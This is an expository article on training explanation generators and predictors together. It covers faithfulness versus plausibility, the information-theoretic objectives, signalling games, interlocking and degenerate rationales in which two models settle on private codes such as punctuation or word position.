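# Cooperative and adversarial training of explanations, and whether the explanations are faithful

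## Explanations passed between two trained models

Machine-learning classifiers often give accurate answers without giving a reason that a person could check. One family of methods addresses this by training two models together. A generator produces an explanation, and a predictor must output the correct label from that explanation alone. If the predictor succeeds, the explanation contained enough information to determine the label, and researchers hope that a person who reads it will learn why the label is what it is. The first explanations were short selections of words from product reviews. By 2026, some researchers were using a similar approach with written descriptions of a language model's internal states.

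Two models that train together can settle on signals that work between them but mislead everyone else. Much of the research is about when this happens and how to prevent or detect it.

Beer reviews are the usual example, and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) uses one from BeerAdvocate. The reviewer found the beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", compared it to swamp water and complained of "no head, no lacing" (lacing is the foam that clings to the glass). The label, which concerns only appearance, is negative. A generator selects a few words of the review, and a predictor predicts the rating from them. One system kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". An older design, which Lei and colleagues published in 2016, kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". A third system kept a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no". A reader who saw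 "pretty gross" would guess the rating at once, but the third system's selection gives very little evidence for it.

Researchers call such a selection a rationale: an explanation made of part of the input, with the rest masked out. The mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each word. If xᵢ is the word at position i and zᵢ is its entry in the mask, then the rationale at that position is

rᵢ = zᵢ · xᵢ

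so a one keeps the word and a zero blanks it. Take the end of the review as six tokens: no / head / , / no / lacing / full stop. The mask 0 0 0 1 1 0 leaves "no lacing". The blanks stay in place, which means that the predictor sees where the kept words stood as well as what they are. The words with a zero form the complement, the part of the input that the rationale leaves out. Limits on the number of kept words, and on how scattered they may be, stop the generator from simply passing on the whole review.

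### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked their field to stop mixing up two ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that people who dislike a beer use more commas, and it rates beers only by counting commas. The swamp-water review has five. "It has five commas" is then a faithful but implausible explanation of the negative rating. Highlighting "pretty gross" would be plausible but unfaithful, since the classifier didn't use those words. In this example, an explanation is faithful if it matches how the classifier produced the rating, regardless of whether the beer actually looked bad.

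Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the second kind of error. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it encourages the judge to rely on it without good reason. Such explanations are also easy to produce, since a text generator trained on human-written explanations will sound like them whatever the classifier did.

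Asking people to judge the explanations doesn't solve this. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, but none would reflect how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human ratings measure plausibility, and that user performance doesn't measure faithfulness either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. On that view, pursuing plausibility for its own sake is an ethical problem.

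This seems right as a warning, but it doesn't solve the practical difficulty. A perfectly faithful explanation is useless if nobody can read it, so a method needs some faithfulness and some readability. There is also no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation to lose something, and asked for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Six years later a thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and rely on proxies that can disagree.

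### How much a rationale tells the predictor

Training a generator and a predictor uses a more tractable measure, which is how much information the rationale contains about the label. Measuring this requires only three quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y whose values y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

and its unit, with logarithms to base 2, is the bit. Two equally likely labels give exactly 1 bit. If one label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, after someone has seen the rationale R.

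Mutual information is the reduction:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R)

If positive and negative reviews are equally common, and every rationale moves the odds to nine to one in favor of one label or the other, then the rationales carry 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the label.

Cross-entropy measures how badly a predictor does. If p gives the true frequencies and q the predictor's probabilities, it is

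H(p;q) = −Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

For a single review with a known label, the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer. It is 0.15 bits if that probability was 0.9, 1 bit if it was 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it was 0.1. Software usually takes natural logarithms, which only rescales the numbers. Averaged over many reviews, the penalty can't fall below H(Y|R), and it equals H(Y|R) only when the predictor's probabilities match the true frequencies for each rationale. The average penalty can therefore fall if the predictor gets better at predicting labels from the rationales it receives, or if the generator selects rationales that leave less uncertainty about the label.

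*Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) applies the data processing inequality to signals. If a receiver learns about the world only through a signal, the receiver's actions can't carry more information about the world than the signal does. Similarly, a rationale can't carry more information about the label than the full review does.

These formulas depend only on how reliably each rationale goes with each label, not on the ordinary meanings of the words. Swapping two words wherever they appear in the rationales leaves the mutual information unchanged.

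### Who gains when a loss falls

A loss is a number that measures error, and training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss or, in some designs, to raise it. Training is cooperative when two models are both trained to lower the same loss, and adversarial when one is trained to lower it and the other to raise it.

The generator and the predictor in the beer example are both trained to reduce the predictor's error. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third player, a complement predictor, which predicts the label from the words the generator left out. It is meant to expose rationales that omit the real evidence. In the table, a plus sign means that the player is trained to lower the loss in that column, a minus sign means that it is trained to raise it, and a zero means that the loss is not used in its training.

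| Player | Predictor's error, from the rationale | Complement predictor's error, from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | + | − |
| Predictor | + | 0 |
| Complement predictor | 0 | + |

Remove the last row and the last column, and what remains is the purely cooperative design. With them, the generator cooperates with the predictor and opposes the complement predictor at the same time, so the words "cooperative" and "adversarial" describe a relation between two players over one loss and not a whole system. (The minus sign is slightly too simple. The generator gains from raising the complement predictor's error only until that error exceeds the predictor's by a set margin.)

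In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) train an explainer to pick words from a text and send them to a simple model called the layperson, which has to reproduce an existing classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Their score, the communication success rate, is the fraction of texts on which the layperson's output matches the classifier's. When they train the explainer and the layperson jointly, they update both to reduce the layperson's cross-entropy and leave the classifier unchanged.

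### A signalling game with two punctuation marks

Treviso and Martins based their framework on signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis used in *Convention* (1969) to analyse how a convention can arise without anyone agreeing on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises his view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. For example, driving on the right perpetuates itself because nobody gains by driving on the left alone, and it is arbitrary because everyone driving on the left would have worked as well. W. V. Quine wrote in his foreword to Lewis's book that words are arbitrary too, since "big" could have meant "small".

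In a signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players receive 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The simplest version, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses to present Lewis's theory, has two states and two signals. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) lists all the available rules, four for the sender and four for the receiver.

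Here, the game's state is the label of a review, which is positive or negative with equal probability. The sender is the generator and the receiver is the predictor. Assume that the generator can already tell the label from the full review, and that it may keep only one token, either a full stop or a comma. Practically every review contains both, so the generator can choose either. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* mentions this code as one that a cooperative pair might arrive at. The table gives the predictor's accuracy for every combination of rules.

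| Generator's rule | "." → positive, "," → negative | "." → negative, "," → positive | Always positive | Always negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive → ".", negative → "," | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Positive → ",", negative → "." | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "." | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "," | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most of the cells are easy to check. For example, if the generator always keeps only a full stop, the predictor gives the same answer to every review and is right about half the time.

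Two of the 16 pairs reach full accuracy. In one, the full stop means "positive", and in the other it means "negative". In both pairs, the mutual information between label and mark is 1 bit, and a confident predictor's cross-entropy is zero. More data wouldn't distinguish them, because they earn the same payoff on every review. In the two pairs with 0% accuracy, the mark still carries a full bit about the label, but the predictor always maps it to the wrong label. The payoff therefore depends on whether the two models use the mark in the same way.

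A working code tends to stay in place because, from either of the pairs with full accuracy, a change of rule by one side alone lowers accuracy to 50% or 0%. Four other pairs are stable but useless. In these, the generator ignores the label and the predictor ignores the mark, so neither side can improve accuracy by changing alone. Skyrms reviews what happens when populations of senders and receivers evolve and the more successful rules spread. When the two states are equally likely, almost every starting point leads to a working code. When one state is much more likely than the other, some populations end up ignoring the signals, since always choosing the act that suits the common state already succeeds most of the time. These results concern populations, not neural networks, although Skyrms notes that the same equations also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning. They suggest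 that which of the two codes emerges depends on an arbitrary starting point.

If the full stop is replaced with the word "lovely" and the comma with the word "gross", and the generator can send either one, every number in the table stays the same. A pair of models in which "gross" stands for a good-looking beer scores 100%, the same as a pair in which it stands for a bad-looking one, so the shared payoff does not favour the ordinary meaning. A human who reads the rationales in plain English would be wrong about every review with the first pair and right about every review with the second, and could not tell from the accuracy score which pair it was.

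Real training is less symmetrical than this. A generator that selects words can keep "gross" only where a reviewer wrote it, and reviewers write it mostly about beers they dislike. This gives the ordinary reading an advantage that comes from the reviews rather than the payoff. The advantage is a decent reason to expect sensible rationales some of the time, but it doesn't extend to tokens that occur in every review, like the full stop. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* claims that any cooperative design of this kind is in theory open to such private codes, provided the generator is powerful enough to guess the label accurately.

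The game also challenges an assumption in *The Explanation Game*, where Treviso and Martins use communication success as a criterion for how plausible an explanation is. This makes sense when the layperson is human, but a layperson model trained alongside the explainer could reach a high success rate with either code. They warn that joint training needs special care to rule out "trivial" protocols, and they also ran experiments with human readers.

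Even if common interest permits arbitrary codes, simply setting the generator against the predictor would be a mistake, because a generator trained against its only reader will usually end up giving it little information. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez studied signalling games with random payoffs and three states, 1,500 games for each level of common interest. Common interest was complete when sender and receiver ranked the acts identically in every state, and conflict was complete when their rankings were reversed in every state. The share of games in which informative signals could survive at equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. A few games sustained such signals even under complete conflict. In one that they constructed, the receiver's acts carried 0.67 bits about the state, out of a possible 1.58. The complement predictor avoids the problem because it is a separate player, and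 the generator still shares an objective with the predictor.

### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

In writing about explanations, "cooperative" and "adversarial" can also describe the relationship between people. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing from an explanation. This is true of engineers debugging their own model, and more or less true of a company that builds a tool for diagnosing skin cancer together with the doctors who will use it. A context is adversarial when the parties have opposed interests. Their main example is a bank that has rejected a loan application. The applicant may want to show that the decision was discriminatory, while the bank, which has to supply the explanation, has a strong incentive to give one that the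 applicant cannot contest.

Bordt and colleagues consider local post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm computes for a single decision after an opaque model has made it. They start from the legal purpose of explanations. An applicant who wants to contest a bank's decision, or to do better next time, needs a true explanation. They then argue that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, so several explanations are defensible and the bank can choose among them.

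The bank can choose from many explanations without tampering with anything. It can pick the algorithm. For one prediction about a person's income, one common method gave the first of twelve features a large share of the credit, while another credited mainly the ninth. The bank can also pick the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. Some methods compare the applicant against reference data, which the bank can pick too. Counterfactual explanations state what change would have reversed the decision, and Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different ones for each individual in a standard credit dataset with 20 features.

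A true explanation can mislead just as well as a false one. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a woman with an income of €50,000 whom a bank refuses a loan. The bank truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of €100,000, but not that she would also have got it with €50,000 if she had been a man.

Bordt and colleagues add that using an outside examiner doesn't solve the problem. The examiner must be able to query the model to check whether the explanations fit it at all, and might as well use that access to test the model for discrimination directly. They say this makes the explanations entirely redundant. That claim seems too strong, since an explanation might still help an examiner decide where to look, but their main argument doesn't depend on it. Their legal analysis covers the EU's data protection regulation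 and the AI Act, which was still a draft when they wrote.

Whether training is cooperative and whether a context is cooperative are separate matters. The first depends on which losses the models are trained to minimize, and the second on what people do with the output. A bank could train an explainer and a receiving model on a shared loss, with no opponent, and its engineers could use the explanations to find bugs. The next day the bank could send rejected applicants explanations from the same explainer, with identical parameters. The bank could even train twenty such pairs, keep those that are equally accurate, and deploy the one whose explanations are hardest to challenge. The shared loss would not penalize that choice. Similarly, engineers could use a system trained with an opponent to find bugs.

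The objection of Bordt and colleagues applies most directly when someone adds an explainer to a finished classifier, as Treviso and Martins do. The predictor in the beer example reads only the rationale, so it seems closer to what researchers call an inherently interpretable model. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had examined them in an adversarial setting. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that inherent interpretability is a claim that someone has to verify. The predictor in the punctuation game also reads only the rationale, and whoever trains it could pick either code without losing any accuracy.

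## Training a generator and a predictor on a shared loss

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained their generator on beer reviews and star ratings, without examples of correct rationales. Instead, they required a rationale to be short and to be enough to predict the rating. Much of the later work keeps this design and changes one part of it.

For a whole review X with the mask M, the rationale (now written Z) is

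Z = M ⊙ X

where ⊙ means multiplication position by position.

In each training step, the generator gives every word a probability of being kept, and a random draw with those probabilities produces a mask. The predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, receives Z and outputs a rating. The cost of that draw is

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ Mₜ + λ₂ Σ |Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|

and both models train to lower its average. The second term counts the kept words. The third counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, which makes one phrase of five words cheaper than five scattered words. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers that the researchers choose.

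For the six tokens no / head / , / no / lacing / full stop, the mask 0 0 0 1 1 0 keeps "no lacing", which is two words and two switches. The mask 0 1 0 0 1 0 keeps "head" and "lacing", which is two words and four switches. With λ₁ = 0.0003 per word and λ₂ = 0.0006 per switch, a setting that Lei and colleagues used, the penalties are 0.0018 and 0.0030. Such small penalties matter because the ratings run from 0 to 1, and the best predictor had a mean squared error of only 0.0087 when it read whole reviews. Keeping all 145 words of an average review would add a length penalty of about 0.044, five times that error.

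Later papers mostly use cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, for example, splits the appearance ratings into positive and negative at a threshold of 0.6. The generator and the predictor then jointly minimize the predictor's average cross-entropy, with limits on how long and how fragmented the selection can be. The same paper suggests that using two labels instead of numerical ratings makes private codes more likely, because the generator gets less feedback.

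### Getting a gradient through a choice of words

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor but fails at the mask. Suppose a small change in the generator raises the probability of keeping "gross" from 0.50 to 0.51. With the same random numbers, the draw almost always gives the same mask, so the loss doesn't change and the derivative is zero. When the mask does change, the loss jumps. The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly, but a review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ masks, about 4 × 10⁴³, which is too many for any computer to sum over.

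Lei and colleagues use a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. It rests on the identity

gradient of the average cost = average of [cost × gradient of log p(M|X)]

where p(M|X) is the generator's probability of drawing the mask M. The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few sampled masks are enough for an estimate. The method needs the value of the cost for each sampled mask, but not its derivative with respect to the mask.

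In a one-word example, the generator keeps the word with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the only parameter and p is currently 0.5. The loss is 0.2 with the word and 1.0 without it. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 if the sample keeps the word and −p = −0.5 if it doesn't. Multiplying this by the loss gives a gradient estimate of either 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 or 1.0 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The average is −0.2, which is the correct gradient, so raising a lowers the expected loss. But half of the samples have the wrong sign, and the noise is much worse with 145 words. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the loss, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a baseline of 0.6, both samples give −0.2.

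The Gumbel-softmax relaxation avoids the jump by making the choice slightly soft. Assume that the generator must choose one word out of several, with probabilities pᵢ. Adding a certain kind of random noise Gᵢ to each log pᵢ and taking the word with the largest sum gives a correct random draw. (The noise is Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), with uᵢ uniform between 0 and 1.) Taking the largest is the step without a useful derivative, so the relaxation replaces it with

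Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

where τ is a temperature. If three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise comes out as 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the second word wins. At τ = 1 the three weights are 0.38, 0.51 and 0.10, and at τ = 0.1 they are 0.05, 0.95 and almost 0. Every weight now changes smoothly with the probabilities, and ordinary gradients can flow through the selection. The price is that, during training, the predictor receives a faint trace of words that the final mask will remove.

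### The review data

The beer reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users give each beer an overall score and separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste. The dataset has about 1.5 million reviews. For 994 of them, annotators marked which aspect each sentence describes. These marks serve only as a test.

Ratings of different aspects of a beer, such as appearance and taste, have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict the appearance rating from a sentence about taste. Lei and colleagues therefore selected 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the ratings differ more than usual. They left out taste because it remained too strongly correlated with the overall score.

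They then measured precision, the share of selected words that fall in sentences about the right aspect. Their generator reached 96% for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate, while keeping 14%, 7% and 7% of the text. Selecting words by attention weights, the weights with which a neural network averages over its input, gave 81%, 88% and 65%. The generator's results are good, particularly since it was trained without labels for which sentences discuss which aspect. But this test is fairly lenient, because even a full stop in the appearance sentence counts as correct. Agreement with annotators is also closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

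Their other experiment needed no marked sentences. They trained the system to find similar questions on the forum AskUbuntu. Rationales with about 12% of a question's words retrieved slightly better matches than the full question body, with a mean average precision of 54.6 against 53.0. The body presumably contains a lot of noise.

Many later papers also use TripAdvisor hotel reviews, in which guests rate aspects such as location, service and cleanliness. For a small test set, annotators marked the words that support these ratings.

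### Selecting features to explain a given model

The same pair of models appears in research on feature selection, which applies to any kind of input, not just text. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) starts with a trained classifier and trains two more networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector picks k features of each input, and the predictor is trained to match the classifier's probabilities using only those features. The method, L2X, uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation at a temperature of 0.1. It draws k soft choices and keeps the largest weight each feature received. It needs no labels, because the classifier supplies the targets. After training, one pass through the selector explains an input, whereas older methods that probe the classifier directly need thousands of queries per input.

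L2X keeps the same number of features for every input. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary, so that an easy case can have a shorter explanation than a hard one. It trains the selector with an actor-critic method, a relative of the policy gradient, in which a third network supplies a baseline. This makes INVASE slow to train, according to *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026). INVASE minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the label's distribution given all features and its distribution given only the selected ones. That divergence is the average of log p(Y|X) − log p(Y|Z). The first term doesn't depend on the selection, so minimizing the divergence again means minimizing the cross-entropy.

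Treviso and Martins do something similar with text, training an explainer and a layperson to match a classifier's decisions. The joint loss combines the layperson's cross-entropy with the explainer's squared error in predicting the classifier's internal representation. The second term is meant to tie the explanation to how the classifier works. To prevent trivial codes, they bar the explainer from sending very common function words and, by the end of training, show it the classifier's decision only 20% of the time. They use sparsemax to get gradients, since it assigns weights smoothly and can still set some of them to exactly zero.

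The results with human readers differ between two tasks. On film reviews, the explainer sent 2.7 words on average, and people who saw only those words matched the classifier 97% of the time, close to the layperson model's 98.5%. In the other task, which was to decide how a sentence relates to a premise, the explainer sent words from the premise and the reader also saw the full sentence. The layperson model matched the classifier 93.5% of the time, but people did so only 58% of the time. With three simpler explanation methods for the same classifier, people matched it between 66% and 73% of the time. Word order can't explain the gap between people and the model, since neither received the words in order. The gap looks a lot like the result of a private code between the explainer and the layperson model, although Treviso and Martins conclude only that the task needs more sophisticated explainers.

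*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) shows that the 2016 method, L2X and INVASE all maximize versions of one likelihood, and that an important difference between them is where the targets come from, which affects what their selections explain.

| Method | Target in training | What the selection explains |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Reviewers' ratings | How words relate to ratings in the data |
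| L2X | A given model's probabilities | That model, through a new predictor |
| INVASE, as Senetaire and colleagues classify it | A given model's output | That model, through a new predictor |
| Treviso and Martins, joint training | A given classifier's decision | That classifier, through the layperson |

Relying on a new predictor limits L2X's explanations. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X implicitly trains a surrogate, a second model that imitates the original one. The surrogate, not the original, receives the selected words. In the earlier example, the classifier rates beers by counting commas. If reviewers who write "gross" also use many commas, then "gross" predicts the classifier's output well, and L2X may select it even though the classifier ignores the word. The selection would show which words carry information about the classifier's output, not which words the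 classifier used.

### What the shared loss achieves at best

Once the predictor has learned the true frequencies for each rationale, the average cross-entropy is at its lower limit:

loss = H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Y;Z)

Neither model can change H(Y), so the only way left to lower the loss is to raise the mutual information I(Y;Z). Suppose the labels are balanced, and the generator can keep either a phrase that moves the odds to nine to one or one that moves them to three to one. The lowest possible loss is 0.47 bits with the first phrase and 0.81 bits with the second, so an ideal pair will choose the first.

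An ideal pair requires a predictor flexible enough to learn the true probabilities for whatever the generator sends, a generator flexible enough to represent the best selection rule, and enough training data for averages over it to match averages over new reviews. The guarantee of maximum mutual information also requires cross-entropy loss. With squared error, as in the 2016 method, the ideal pair instead minimizes the remaining variance of the rating, as the analysis of regression in *Explaining by Removing* implies. If the targets come from a given model, the mutual information is with that model's output, and it is with the actual label only if the model's probabilities are the true ones. Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the amount of information, and the two punctuation codes from the signalling game also reach the maximum.

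Finally, training has to find the best possible pair of models. Gradient descent does not guarantee this, and there is a specific reason to expect difficulty with this design.

### Interlocking

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes a pair that gets stuck. Imagine reviews with two sentences, of which the generator selects one. Sentence 1 is more informative, but the generator happens to start out by selecting sentence 2. The predictor learns to use sentence 2 and learns nothing about sentence 1. If the generator now tries sentence 1, the predictor does badly, so the generator goes back to sentence 2, and the predictor gets even more practice with it. The paper gives example losses for this situation, which both models share:

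| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome has a loss of 1. But from the pair with a loss of 2, a change by either model alone raises their shared loss.

A generator that never selects sentence 1 cannot learn to select it through small steps that each lower the loss, even if the predictor adapts fully after every step. Let π be the probability that the generator selects sentence 1, and suppose that only these two predictors exist. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a weighted average of two numbers in the table, so it is linear in π. The loss is 20 − 19π for the predictor fitted to sentence 1 and 2 + 8π for the other. If the predictor adapts fully, the loss at each π is the lower of these two values. It rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.33 at π =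 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1, so any small step away from π = 0 increases the loss.

The general argument is similar. For each possible predictor, the loss is a straight line in π. The loss with the best predictor for each π is the minimum of these lines, which is always concave, meaning that it can bend down but never up. This is because a single predictor used for a mixture of selections can't do better, on average, than separate predictors each fitted to one selection. Concave functions have their minima at the ends of the range, where the generator always makes the same choice, and one of these minima may be at the wrong end.

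A concave loss doesn't always trap the generator, since a straight line that slopes down toward the right answer is also concave. In the example, the slope at π = 0 is the current predictor's loss on sentence 1 minus its loss on sentence 2, or 10 − 2 = 8. If the predictor had generalized well enough to have a lower loss on sentence 1 than on sentence 2 without training on sentence 1, the slope would be negative and the generator would escape. The theorem therefore shows that a trap is possible, but whether there is one depends on how the predictor handles unfamiliar words. Lei and colleagues saw poor rationales in the first rounds of training and good ones after a few more, which suggests that the generator often escapes in ordinary training.

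Better optimization helps with interlocking, where the pair has a higher loss than it could have, but not with a private code, because a pair that communicates through punctuation may already have the lowest loss possible.

Ellinson and colleagues found that penalizing rationale length too heavily early in training can similarly leave the two models in a poor local minimum. They start with almost no length penalty and increase it with the square of the training time, so that the models learn to predict before they learn to shorten rationales.

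### A second predictor with soft attention

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a remedy named A2R ("attention-to-rationale"). The generator gives the sentences attention weights that add up to 1. These weights determine the hard mask for the usual predictor, and they also scale the sentences for a second predictor, which receives all of them. If the generator puts 5% of the weight on sentence 1, the second predictor still receives a weak version of it in every review and can learn to use it. The gradient then increases the sentence's weight.

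Soft attention wouldn't be a good explanation by itself. The second predictor usually does best with some of both sentences, and a sentence with a small weight can still change the prediction. A hard mask at least keeps the unselected sentences out of the predictor's input. A2R therefore penalizes the gap between the two predictors' outputs:

generator and attention predictor minimize: attention predictor's error + λ · gap

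rationale predictor minimizes: its own error + λ · gap

The gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. All three players are trained to lower their losses, and none is rewarded for another's error, so the training is still cooperative. The generator receives no gradient from the rationale predictor, and the researchers discard the attention predictor after training.

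The paper proves that the soft version has a convex loss, and therefore no false minima, but only under assumptions that are hard to check in practice. It also treats a special case in which the predictor has unlimited power and the word vectors all point in different directions. In that case, any set of nonzero weights lets the predictor recover the whole text and gives the same loss, so only the gap penalty could favour the better sentence. The theory is suggestive, but most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

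Two of these experiments deliberately induce interlocking. In one, the researchers first trained the rationale predictor for 10, 15 or 20 rounds on only the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained the full system to explain ratings of aroma or palate. In the other, they put a comma or a full stop before the first sentence as a clue to the label, with a strength of 0.7 to 0.8. The table shows some of the harder settings. F1 is high only if a selection covers most of the words that annotators marked and little else.

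| Setting | F1, 2016 design | F1, A2R | First sentence selected, 2016 design | First sentence selected, A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 20 rounds | 11.0 | 46.3 | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 rounds | 5.5 | 45.5 | 63.9% | 27.5% |
| Palate, 20 rounds | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Aroma, clue of 0.8 | 3.4 | 53.2 | 99.9% | 29.8% |
| Palate, clue of 0.8 | 0.6 | 43.5 | 100% | 29.6% |

A2R recovers in every setting except palate with 20 rounds. Removing the gap penalty there left only soft attention to guide the generator, which still chose the first sentence 97.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from, which would mean interlocking isn't the cause. Accuracy was a poor indicator of this failure throughout. In the last row, the 2016 design predicted 82.0% of labels correctly and A2R 83.6%, although the 2016 design almost never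 selected the right words and A2R often did.

On unaltered beer reviews the differences are much smaller. F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but was nearly the same for appearance, at 72.8 and 72.9. On film reviews, where the marked reasons are many short phrases, it rose from 24.1 to 34.9. Early in training on aroma and palate, the 2016 design selected sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews, but it had no problem as severe with appearance. This fits the idea that interlocking causes the difference. However, some of the improvement may come from A2R replacing the noisy policy gradient with a steadier one from the attention predictor.

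## How a shared loss can reward an uninformative explanation

A generator and a predictor can avoid interlocking, reach the lowest possible loss and still produce useless rationales. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* shows this with a small example. Each text has a label, 0 or 1, that the full text always determines. The generator keeps only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. The predictor checks which end of the text the remaining word came from, so it is always right. If 0 stands for a negative rating, the rationale for the swamp-water review is its first word, "really".

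The paper's term for this is degeneration. A degenerate rationale signals the label through something trivial, such as punctuation or position, and leaves out the words that explain the label.

The rationale "really" meets two of the paper's three conditions for a good rationale. It is compact, and it is sufficient, which means that it predicts the label as well as the full text does. It fails the condition of comprehensiveness, under which the complement must not contain enough information to predict the label. With h as a fixed positive margin, the condition is

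H(Y|complement) ≥ H(Y|rationale) + h

In the example, both entropies are zero because "pretty gross" and all the other evidence are still in the complement. The cooperative loss doesn't depend on how well the complement predicts the label, so training doesn't penalize leaving the evidence there.

Training can even favour the code over a good rationale. With the weights given earlier, selecting "no lacing" adds 0.0018 to the 2016 loss, while selecting a single word at the start or end of the review adds 0.0009, for one word and one switch. If both predict the rating equally well, the code gives the lower loss.

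The code may also predict the rating better than real evidence does. A short phrase usually leaves some doubt about the rating, while a generator that has read the whole review can send its own best guess. Tightening the length limit, which is supposed to make rationales readable, therefore increases the code's advantage over real evidence.

### Information in the mask

Because the blanks stay in place, the predictor can recover the mask from the rationale, as long as a blank can't be mistaken for a real word. If X_M stands for the kept words, the chain rule for mutual information gives

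I(Y;Z) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;X_M|M)

The term I(Y;M) is the information that the mask alone carries about the label, and I(Y;X_M|M) is the additional information the kept words provide once the mask is known.

If the two labels in the first-word example are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. The mask determines the label, so H(Y|M) is zero and I(Y;M) is 1 bit. The mask and the words together can't carry more than 1 bit about the label, so the words add nothing. If the generator followed the rule in only 90% of the reviews with each label, the mask would carry 0.53 bits, and the words could add at most 0.47.

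Choosing one position out of 100 gives 100 possible masks, so a mask can carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, far more than the one bit needed to encode a binary label.

| Selection from 100 words | Possible masks | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 100 | 6.6 |
| Two words, anywhere | 4,950 | 12.3 |
| Ten words, anywhere | about 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 |
| Ten words in a row | 91 | 6.5 |

Requiring the words to be adjacent removes most of the capacity but leaves more than six times what a binary label needs. Limits on length and fragmentation therefore can't rule out a code.

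The formula has to be read with care because the mask can carry information about the label even when the generator uses no private code. If reviewers tend to save their complaints for the end, a generator that selects real complaints will keep late words in negative reviews, and its masks will be correlated with the label. Information in the words can also belong to a private code. In the signalling game, if full stops and commas are scattered through the reviews at random, the mask reveals almost nothing, and the selected punctuation mark carries the bit.

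The mask and the words can also carry the same information. If every review ends with a full stop and none begins with one, the token kept by the first-word rule reveals the label even without its position. In the formula, the whole bit counts toward the mask only because the mask comes first in the sum.

### Higher accuracy with worse rationales

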